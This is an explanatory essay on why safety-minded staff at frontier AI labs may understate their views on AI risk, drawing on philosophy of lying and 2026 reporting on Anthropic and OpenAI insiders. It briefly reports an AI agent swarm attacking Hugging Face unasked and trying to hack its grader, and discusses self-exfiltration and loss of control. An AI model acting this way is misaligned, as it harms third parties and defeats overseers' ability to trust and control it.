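# Strategic reticence about AI risk among safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies

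## The companies, their safety staff and the views they may hold back

Strategic reticence about AI risk is when someone stays silent about the danger, or understates it, because they expect this to do the world more good than candour would. Some employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems think those systems could cause a catastrophe. They took their jobs at least partly to make one less likely, but some of them say less about the danger in public than they believe.

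A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These are large businesses. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Their models can be powerful too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security holes across nearly every major operating system and browser. It wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in the cheapest runs for under $50. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on safety. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D+ for its plans and research on preventing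 the very worst outcomes.

Those worst outcomes mostly involve AI that doesn't exist yet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, because AI research is itself intellectual work. A system that can do it could help build a successor that does it better, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry and warned that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. A person's timelines are their estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

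Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing out its aims line by line. Amodei's main example is an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. No one was hurt, but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. Axios quoted Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as expecting that people who build superintelligence without better alignment will permanently lose control of it, in which case most people could die.

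### Why people who fear AI go to work on it

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* raised the obvious question of why the people warning about AI are racing to build it. Amodei assumes that if his company abstains, the world will either lose the benefits of AI or get it from authoritarian states. He also thinks building it too fast would be reckless, so he wants to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which would push its rivals to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

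A researcher who joins such a company may have more practical reasons. The most capable models are inside the labs, and someone who wants to study how such models go wrong needs access to them. Amodei makes a version of this point when he compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls the current models a gold mine. There is also the hope of influence. An insider can argue for a safer training method, or be in the room when managers decide whether to release something. Christiano took up a new post at OpenAI in September 2026 in order to reduce the risks, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). (Semafor has him joining the nonprofit's safety team, Axios its board and safety committee.)

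A safety-minded employee is someone at a frontier lab who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and counts reducing that risk among their reasons for working there. This isn't quite the same as working on a safety team. Some safety-minded people do research that is clearly relevant to the risk, such as Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies a model's internal calculations to work out how it arrives at its answers. Others work on security or policy. But many people whose work is labeled "alignment" are trying to make a product follow instructions better and don't think much about catastrophe.

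### Four kinds of view

One view a safety-minded employee might hold back is how likely they think a catastrophe is. Researchers call this number a person's p(doom), for "probability of doom", and it varies widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction and others would count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A researcher who privately puts the chance at one in five might tell a podcast host that AI carries real risks, which everyone should take seriously. Her statement would be true, but it would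 be just as true if she thought the chance was one in a thousand, so listeners couldn't infer her estimate from it.

An employee may also keep quiet about how soon she expects AGI. Suppose she thinks it will more likely than not arrive within two years, but tells a reporter only that she expects to see it in her lifetime. Again she has said nothing false, but the reporter will probably assume she means decades. Some lab leaders have been much more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Amodei has repeatedly said that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said AGI is only a "handful of years away".

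An employee's views on AI timelines, unlike her views on most of the other subjects, may rest on evidence that her listeners can't check and that she has promised her employer not to reveal. Lab staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and they have early training data on later models months ahead, as Axios pointed out. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an employee who says little about timelines is keeping a trade secret or has decided that the world is better off not knowing.

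How far alignment is from solved is a more technical matter, which makes it easier to blur. A researcher might give a talk on a method that catches deceptive behaviour in today's models. She doesn't believe it would work on a superintelligence, but nobody asks and she doesn't bring it up. Word choice also matters a great deal. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this "requires more technical work". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said more bluntly in September 2026 that his company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The statements concern different companies and don't contradict each other, but they would give a reader very different ideas of how far alignment is from solved.

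Finally, an employee may think that the race to build these systems should slow down or stop. This view differs from the others because it depends on how much risk a person would accept for the benefits and what they think would happen if their own company quit, as well as on facts about AI. For example, an engineer might believe that every lab, including his own, should immediately stop training more capable models. When an official asks him about regulation, he might truthfully say that he supports outside testing of new models, but not mention his larger belief that the training should stop.

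That engineer would also be at odds with his employer, even now that the companies talk about restraint. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause too. But the Future of Life Institute noted that this support depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, and that no company has promised to go first. In September Amodei went somewhat further. He wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. But he said that slowing the pace does not mean halting the training of models.

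A person's view on one of these matters does not determine their views on the others. Someone may put the odds of catastrophe at 10% and still want to continue development, because they expect a less careful competitor to build AGI first otherwise. Someone else may think AGI is thirty years off and still want a halt. But it is hard to reveal one view without hinting at the rest. If a researcher announces that AGI is two years away and that nobody knows how to control it, her listeners can largely infer what she thinks of the race to build it.

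### Who is listening, and who has to approve

How openly employees speak also depends on their audience, and someone who is completely open over lunch can be guarded on television. Employees speak most freely to colleagues, and they argue in meetings and on internal message boards. A worried researcher can usually write to a manager or an executive without asking permission.

Staff can also complain through formal channels. The Future of Life Institute asked the companies about their whistleblowing policies, the rules for reporting wrongdoing and protecting those who report it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Meta keeps its policy internal but summarizes it in its code of conduct. Anthropic's rules, which it updated in February 2026, let staff ask informally whether something breaches its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. Three companies told the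 Institute which concerns their policies cover. All three included credible safety concerns that break no particular rule, such as loss of control, but only two included misleading statements to outsiders about what AI can do. A researcher could use such a channel to report a worry about a particular model. It is less clear what an investigator would do with her opinion that no company should be building superintelligence.

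Officials mostly hear from executives and policy staff, who present the company's agreed position. That position can change substantially. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators in 2023 to set up federal licensing for AI, then told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. An employee who disagrees can talk to officials privately, and at least two of the companies' whistleblowing policies allow reports directly to a public authority, but neither route lets the employee brief officials as the company's expert.

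Companies watch contact with journalists most closely. A researcher generally needs the communications department's approval to give an on-the-record interview or appear on a podcast, and the department may want the right to edit a podcast before it is released. Approval depends on trust that the researcher won't supply a damaging headline. Researchers who say something too alarming will probably keep their jobs but lose permission to give interviews, and giving more after a clear refusal could get them fired. They therefore learn to use less dramatic language, such as saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" rather than escape, when they mean that it might copy itself out of the company's computers. These practices aren't specific to AI. The staff who handle the requests are employed to protect the company's image, not to judge whether the public needs to hear a particular warning. In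 China, the state can also impose its own restrictions. Beijing has reportedly instructed the AI company DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval.

Companies exert less control over employees' personal social media accounts, which reach the public directly. Usually nobody approves each post in advance, and an alarming post tends to be treated as a smaller offence than an unauthorised interview, though its audience may be just as large. One Anthropic researcher's resignation post in September 2026 drew over 110 million views.

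### What the companies' leaders have already said

These employees' bosses have publicly acknowledged that AI could wipe out humanity, so the employees are not keeping that possibility secret. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leaders from Meta signed. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they hoped a succinct statement would help.

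Lab leaders were still saying something similar three years later. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Amodei told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". That phrase includes extinction but does not mention it explicitly.

How much the companies emphasize AI risk varies between companies and over time. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while its corporate communications rarely mentioned them. Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and wrote ten years later that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". An outsider can't easily tell whether he had changed his view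 or only how he expressed it. At a Security Council meeting, he warned that "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

The 2023 statement also committed its signatories to very little. Someone could sign it while putting the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, and it gives no date. It calls for making the risk a "global priority" but doesn't specify whether governments should fund research, license the labs or close them. So a safety-minded employee at one of these companies is more likely to hold back how probable she thinks extinction is, how soon she expects it, or that she would like her employer to stop, than the bare claim that AI might kill everyone, which her chief executive may well have signed.

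## What counts as strategic reticence

An employee is being strategically reticent about AI risk when she withholds or understates a belief about the danger on an occasion where it is relevant, because she expects the world to go better than if she spoke plainly. The belief might be, for instance, that AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her expectation can be wrong. If she stays quiet to protect her influence over her employer, she is being strategically reticent even if she never had any influence.

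### What the definition leaves out

Some people play down AI risk because they think it is low. Others can mistake this for concealment, especially if they feel that anyone who understood the problem would be frightened. One example is an exchange under Nate Soares's post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks worried people should be much blunter and tell officials that the race to superintelligence is crazy and ought to stop. One commenter replied that someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% can't honestly say that without adding what kind of stop they want, because a bad one could make things much worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists arguing that the Shah's regime should end, when a great deal depended on how it ended. Someone with this view isn't hiding a belief that AI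 development should simply stop, because they don't believe that.

A researcher isn't being reticent when she doesn't tell her dentist the odds of extinction, because the dentist has no use for them. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, suggested a rough way to tell when a belief is relevant. He argued that people expect each other to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and that they particularly expect a detail if it would let the listener answer many further questions himself. An official deciding how to regulate AI could use a researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to judge how urgent the matter is and what burdens are worth imposing. The estimate would be much less useful to students at a lecture on cheaper training methods. The earlier example of a talk on catching deceptive behaviour in today's models is somewhere in between. The researcher's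 doubts about using her method on a superintelligence are relevant, even though nobody asks, if she presents it as progress towards controlling future systems, but mostly irrelevant if she presents it as a way to fix current products.

Speaking gently does not count as reticence when the speaker doesn't weaken what he believes, as with Soares and another commenter. Soares uses "courage" to refer to what people say, not their tone, and one of his suggested openings tells a senator that he doesn't have to agree. The other commenter states his concerns plainly but signals which of them he expects listeners to find strange. He treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff.

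It is hard to tell from outside why an employee stays silent. She may say nothing about a new model because she signed a confidentiality agreement or is afraid of losing her job. She may also hide her view because her colleagues would think less of her, which social scientists call preference falsification. Some people understate their views by accident. Soares suspects that people who spend their days arguing about whether the risk is 25% or 90% come to think of themselves as uncertain, so when an official asks how bad things look, they talk about their uncertainty and forget to mention that either number would be appalling. A commenter doubted that this happens much, and guessed that people sound unsure mainly because they worry that their position is unpalatable.

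### Silence, understatement, misleading and lying

Suppose an official asks a researcher how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and she privately thinks the chance is 25%.

She could answer that she has an estimate but would rather not give it. Grice calls this opting out, and his example is a speaker who says that his lips are sealed. The official then knows that she has a number and is withholding it. She could instead talk about her company's safety tests and hope he doesn't notice that she never answered. Grice would say that she is quietly violating the expectation that she be informative, and he warned that a speaker who does this is liable to mislead.

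Or she could understate her view and say only that the risk is real. This can mislead through what Grice named implicature, where a speaker conveys something without saying it. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the student, must realise that more information is wanted, and wouldn't have written at all if he didn't mean to help. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it.

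The official can reason about the researcher in much the same way. She knows the subject and seems to be trying to help him. A one in four chance of catastrophe would obviously matter to him, so she would have mentioned it if she believed it. He would then conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that she doesn't believe it.

Listeners are meant to recognize ordinary understatement, as when someone says that a man who broke up all the furniture was "a little intoxicated" (another of Grice's examples). The researcher's understatement, by contrast, protects her only if the official takes it at face value.

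How much the official will infer is less certain than Grice's account suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists many objections to that account, and two apply here. First, the same style of reasoning can support different conclusions. If someone says that some athletes smoke, a listener may infer that not all of them do, or only that the speaker doesn't know whether all of them do. Likewise, the official might decide that the researcher thinks the risk is small, or that she has no firm estimate. Second, Grice assumed that speakers are cooperating, but people in a conversation often have opposing aims. An official who expects company staff to guard their words will read less into a mild answer than one who thinks he is hearing a scientist's frank opinion.

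The researcher could also say that plenty of excellent researchers put the risk below 1%. This may well be true, but she isn't one of them, and she knows what the official will conclude. Philosophers call this kind of remark a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers that her ex has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with her ex last night. The line between paltering and understatement is blurry, but an understatement gives the official a weak version of what the researcher thinks, while her remark about other researchers points him to a view she rejects.

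If she says she puts the risk below 1%, she is lying. On the traditional definition in the same entry, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to someone else with the intention that they believe it. A person therefore can't lie just by leaving something out, but she can lie without speaking if her silence counts as an answer. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and didn't raise his hand in response to questions, and the court treated this as answering no and convicted him of perjury. So if the host of a conference panel asks everyone who puts the risk above 10% to raise a hand, and our researcher keeps hers down, she has arguably lied.

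Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) is a book-length study of where misleading ends and lying begins. Melissa MacAulay and Robert Stainton (2013), in a review of *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, quote her definition. Slips of the tongue and figures of speech aside, people lie if and only if they say something, believe it to be false and "take themselves to be in a warranting context", which means roughly a setting where listeners expect sincerity. The speaker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. (Saul also argues that deliberately misleading people is as bad as lying to them, which her reviewers dispute.)

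It isn't obvious whether a company podcast is a warranting context. *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said* (2012), a review in Times Higher Education, raises the broader question of what marks a setting as one where people have implicitly promised to tell the truth. The Stanford entry on lying discusses two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay. Each knows the other does it, so arguably neither is vouching for what he says. If everyone treated interviews with AI company staff the same way, a false reassurance might not be a lie on Saul's definition. But many listeners probably think a safety researcher is telling them what she believes, and if she knows they think so, she can't claim that nobody was relying on her.

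Strategic reticence covers withholding or understating one's beliefs about AI risk. Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, also counts because it hides the speaker's belief, although it is also meant to give the listener a false one. Lying for the good of the world may have the same motive, but it does not count because it goes beyond withholding or understating a belief.

Philosophers disagree about whether plain silence can deceive. Some hold that a person who keeps you ignorant hasn't deceived you, because you haven't acquired a false belief. Others count it as deception if someone deliberately lets you go on believing something false. Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes deliberate withholding when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. So it matters what the official thought before the meeting. If he had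 no idea what AI researchers believe, the researcher's silence leaves him ignorant. If he assumed that they all consider extinction a fantasy, and she can tell, her silence helps keep him wrong. She may not want him to be wrong, but may accept his mistake as a side effect of staying on good terms with him. Grice's account allows for this, since he wrote that a speaker may intend the listener to draw the conclusion or merely be willing to let him draw it.

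### Four harder cases

In a comment under his post, Soares gave sample sentences to show what he meant by courage, ticking some and crossing out others. In one that he ticked, the speaker calls AI "your most likely cause of death". Another is for someone who is building superintelligence because he thinks he will do it better than the next guy, but who says that ideally every AI company would be shut down. Soares thinks that this person's conduct is perhaps a bit cowardly, but that the statement is courageous if it's true of him.

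One of the crossed sentences is "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk". Soares adds that the speaker believes the danger is substantial. He needs to add this because the words alone don't show it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could say the same thing candidly, while someone who puts it at 90% would be lying, since she doesn't think it unlikely. When the employee who puts it at 25% says it, she is telling the truth, because a one in four chance probably won't happen. But people who hear about unlikely, extreme cases think of something more like an asteroid strike, and she would presumably not describe a one in four chance of her house burning down that way. She is understating her belief, and if she does it to keep the official listening, she is being strategically reticent.

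Another commenter noticed that the ticked sentences are all about what "I" think, while the crossed ones are about what "we can all agree" on or what is worth doing "even if you think" the chance is small. The commenter said the crossed sentences pressure the listener to agree. They also let the speaker avoid committing herself. Soares complained that a similar sentence, about mitigating extreme risks, lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next.

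The next employee uses jargon, perhaps so that nobody can turn her remark into a headline. She says on a podcast that a model might self-exfiltrate, and her colleagues understand what she means. Grice discussed a similar case, in which two adults talk obscurely in front of a child so that only the adults will follow. If that is her reason, she is being candid with specialists and reticent with everyone else. But she may have chosen the technical word because it is more accurate, since "escape" suggests that the model longs to be free, and she may not want to claim that. The host can test this by asking what the word means. If she explains it in plain words, she was probably just being precise, but if her definition is harder to follow than the word, she was probably being reticent.

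An employee who talks only about bioweapons, though superintelligence worries her most, may never say anything false. Soares also crosses out the sentence "Well we can all agree that it'd be bad if AIs were used" by terrorists to make bioweapons. Whether she is being evasive depends on what she was asked. If a committee invited her to testify about biological weapons, she is sticking to the subject. If it asked what worries her most, she has dodged the question, and if she replies that bioweapons do, she has lied. People sometimes defend this choice of topic by pointing out that many in Washington care about bioweapons. Soares responds by asking whether the same people would still say that bioweapons should come first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that they wouldn't, and that they choose the topic because they expect it to be well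 received. He could be wrong about any particular person, but the thought experiment is a good one because it removes the audience's expected reaction and leaves the speaker's actual priorities.

The last employee thinks that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be wonderful but has no chance of happening, so she doesn't call for one. This isn't reticence by itself, because a person can want something and reasonably decide not to campaign for it, just as someone who wishes that nobody had invented nuclear weapons may spend her career on arms control. She becomes reticent if her audience never hears about the wish, which she could state in one sentence without committing herself to any policy. According to one commenter on Soares's post, many people who worry about AI obviously wish that it would stop but have complicated views about how, and end up telling outsiders that stopping is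 naive and that they prefer to continue with some safeguards. Another commenter admitted doing this and was now trying to mention more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

### Mixed motives

People who keep quiet about AI risk can say they are protecting their influence so that they can make AI safer, which is much more flattering than saying they are afraid of looking silly or want to keep their jobs. These motives are also hard to separate, because they usually lead to the same behavior. A researcher who says on a podcast that her company should shut down may lose her manager's trust, and with it both her promotion and her say in how the company tests its models. If she stays quiet, she can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that she did it for the sake of the testing.

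Soares thinks that when people would be uncomfortable saying something far from what everyone around them believes, many confuse that discomfort with a prediction that it would go over poorly. The discomfort can make the prediction feel true. He doesn't have data on how common this is, but it would be surprising if it never happened, since the mistake is comfortable to make and nobody is likely to catch it.

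An AI company employee who joined because she wants a careful company to be at the front can also count almost anything that hurts her employer as bad for the world. She can then treat a gloomy remark that might scare off customers as a setback for AI safety, and the silence she would have kept out of ordinary corporate loyalty becomes strategic reticence. Her reason is still strategic if she sincerely holds it, but she should be suspicious of a theory in which humanity's interests match her employer's so closely, particularly if she owns shares in the company.

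A reasonable rule is that an employee's silence is strategic if the expected benefit to the world would have been enough to keep her quiet even if speaking candidly had carried no personal risk. If she had that benefit in mind but would have spoken up once her job and reputation were safe, it played little part in her silence. Many real cases will be less clear, because people who have chosen their words carefully for years may no longer be making a decision when they do it.

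Nobody can run that experiment on a person, but situations where her influence isn't at stake come close. An anonymous survey protects her reputation as well as her influence, so a candid answer shows that she holds the belief but reveals little about why she hides it. What she does after leaving the company for good is more revealing. If she kept quiet to preserve her influence there, that reason has gone, so continued silence suggests another one, such as a contract or the hope of being rehired. This doesn't work for someone who hides how near she thinks AGI is in order to avoid speeding up the race, because she still has that reason after she resigns.

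Another useful question is whether she would admit to the policy if someone asked her, "Do you tell the public everything you think about this?" If she has thought it through, she can often answer that she doesn't, and that people should bear this in mind when they hear her on a podcast. Saying so has a downside for her, but it makes the omission open. If she would insist that she always speaks her mind, she has moved from reticence to lying. But a refusal to admit the policy doesn't prove that her motive is selfish, since admitting to a secret can sometimes give it away. An employee who says she would rather not reveal how soon she expects AGI, for fear of starting a panic, has more or less revealed that she expects it soon.

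Strategic silence also rests on a prediction, so it should respond to evidence. A friend of Soares's helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and thought it had been slightly too controversial to succeed. Soares had wanted the bill to be far more explicit about extinction. When prominent people began to endorse his blunt book, the friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people could say in public without seeming extreme. This suggests that the friend's caution had rested on a prediction about how people would react, and not only on embarrassment. The friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, which is reasonable because a book can succeed in 2025 where a bill would have failed earlier.

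The most telling sign of strategic reticence may be what an employee does in private. If she says less in public so that her managers will listen to her, she should be raising her concerns with them. It is hard to see her reticence as a way to preserve influence if she has never argued with them about the risk or objected to a release that frightened her.

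## What is known about the gap between private and public views

To show that an employee says less about AI risk in public than she believes, someone has to compare her public statements with her private views. Her interviews and posts are easy to collect, but outsiders usually learn her private views only if a colleague repeats them or she tells a journalist who agrees not to name her. Anonymous surveys can also help if employees like her answer them.

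### Three researchers at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, made the most direct accusation when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

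News reports give different dates for Coxon's post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates it to Monday. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, date it to Wednesday, 9 September. Axios reported that Coxon resigned on Tuesday the 8th, which matches the posting time encoded in the post's ID number on X, a few minutes past eight that evening in New York. It was already the 9th in Europe, which probably explains the newsletter's date.

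Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within the next decade, and in the same post admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. (CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* gave his figure as under 10%, perhaps because someone misread the "greater than" sign.) Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan noted that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity.

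Only Coxon clearly alleged that people say one thing to reporters and another to each other. Hubinger said Coxon was correct but immediately turned to the belief that AI could kill everyone, so he may have been endorsing only that. Marks described what developers believe, not what they tell the press. The claim that senior people soften their language therefore depends mainly on Coxon's account.

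He is a fairly good witness in some ways, because he was reporting conversations he had heard himself and had little to gain. In an interview relayed in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised, and by November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. He also told the interviewer that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, which someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left out.

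But Coxon named nobody and quoted no private remark, so readers can't compare what an executive told him with what the same executive told a newspaper. Four months is also a short time to get to know a company's leaders. Axios gave him some support, since its journalists had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI who sounded increasingly spooked. This makes it more believable that people are privately afraid, but doesn't show that the same people sounded calmer on the record.

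Private fear also may not contradict a measured interview. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% can be frightened over dinner and calm on television without changing her estimate. People exaggerate to friends, too, and may think more carefully about their beliefs when they know strangers will quote them. Coxon's account shows understatement only if the public version left listeners thinking the danger was smaller than the speaker believed.

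### How much of this was already public

Hubinger's figure was no higher than one his chief executive, Amodei, had already given. In June 2025, Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian summary of earlier Axios reporting, gave Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as 10% to 25%. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so the two aren't quite comparable, but it should not have surprised anyone who knew Amodei's.

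Whatever its executives said in interviews, Anthropic had also put the worst case in writing. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that catastrophic risk was low for the moment but that it was becoming less confident of this, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing included "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors.

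The September posts added claims about what colleagues believe, which one employee's estimate doesn't provide. Hubinger wrote "we", and Marks wrote about AI developers in general. They were saying that a belief many people would consider eccentric is ordinary among their colleagues. An outsider who had read Amodei's estimate could have supposed that he was unusually gloomy or was promoting his product, and that his company's engineers disagreed.

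The posts were still vague about how likely a catastrophe is. Of the three men, only Hubinger gave a probability, and his ">10%" could mean anything from just over 10% to near certainty. Measuring the gap between private and public estimates would require one of each from the same person, which these posts don't provide.

### What happened afterwards

Anthropic declined to comment on its employees' posts, according to TRT Haber, but gave CNN a general statement that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks. Hubinger soon followed up by citing the company's risk report and saying that present models pose little danger. This does not contradict his original estimate, which was about the next decade. According to TRT Haber, he worried that AI would soon be able to improve itself.

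Hubinger also continued to speak publicly. On 12 September, when Amodei published his essay about slowing the pace of development, Hubinger posted that he agreed and that "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). On 24 November, eleven weeks after he had backed Coxon, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead.

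Anthropic evidently didn't fire Hubinger, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his warning could complicate the sale. His case is evidence that lab employees who talk plainly about extinction don't automatically lose their jobs. It is weaker evidence about how others would fare, because Hubinger leads a team and his chief executive published an essay within days that Hubinger could agree with. A junior engineer at a company whose leaders dislike the subject might fare worse. Outsiders also can't see whether managers now listen to Hubinger more or less than before, and strategic reticence is supposed to prevent that loss of influence.

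### The anonymous accounts of November 2026

Mills, a reporter at Axios, based her article on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff had argued about whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control the models, but others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

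Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees at frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that the arguments took place. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that the article includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first.

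This is better evidence than Coxon's post that some employees disagree with their companies' public positions, because it comes from many people. It also shows what they disagree about. Some of the insiders want training to stop, which goes beyond anything Anthropic or OpenAI has publicly proposed. An employee who thinks training should stop but never says so under her own name is holding back a belief.

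The article can't show how common such people are. Mills quoted sources both inside and outside the companies and didn't say how many of the two dozen were staff. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the workforce or most of it. It's also unclear what these people had said in public before. Most had probably said nothing, which would make them silent rather than misleading, and talking to a reporter is itself a way of telling the public. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK, but Congress can't question them without knowing who they are.

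The complaint about executives is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps Marks was thinking of senior researchers, and Mills's sources of the people who run the business. Or the sources may have worked mainly at OpenAI, while Marks knew Anthropic best. It is also possible that executives are as worried as Marks said but their staff judge them by their actions. An executive who is privately terrified but releases the model anyway can look much like one who hasn't understood the danger. In that case, Coxon and Mills's sources would be describing the same people from different distances. No public evidence settles which explanation is right.

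### What surveys can and can't add

A good survey could measure what share of a company's staff hold a view. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran among machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI systems, the typical respondent said 10%.

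This result is strange because extinction through loss of control of AI shouldn't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The wording evidently made a large difference, perhaps because describing a specific disaster makes it easier to imagine. A gap of five percentage points between someone's answers to a survey and to a reporter could therefore come from differences in how the question was phrased rather than from concealment.

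The survey also polled machine learning researchers in general, four years before Coxon resigned. It shows that substantial worry about extinction already existed well outside the safety teams. But it can't show that lab employees hide their worry, because it didn't single them out or ask what they say in public.

To measure reticence directly, a survey would have to ask lab employees how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they would say if a journalist asked them the same question, and most of them would have to reply. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 employees, 400 answer, and 200 of those put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. If none of the other 600 agree with them, the true share is 20%, and if all of them do, it is 80%. The usual assumption that people who don't answer resemble those who do is doubtful here. Worried employees may be more eager to answer because they care about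 the subject, or less eager because they don't trust a promise of anonymity.

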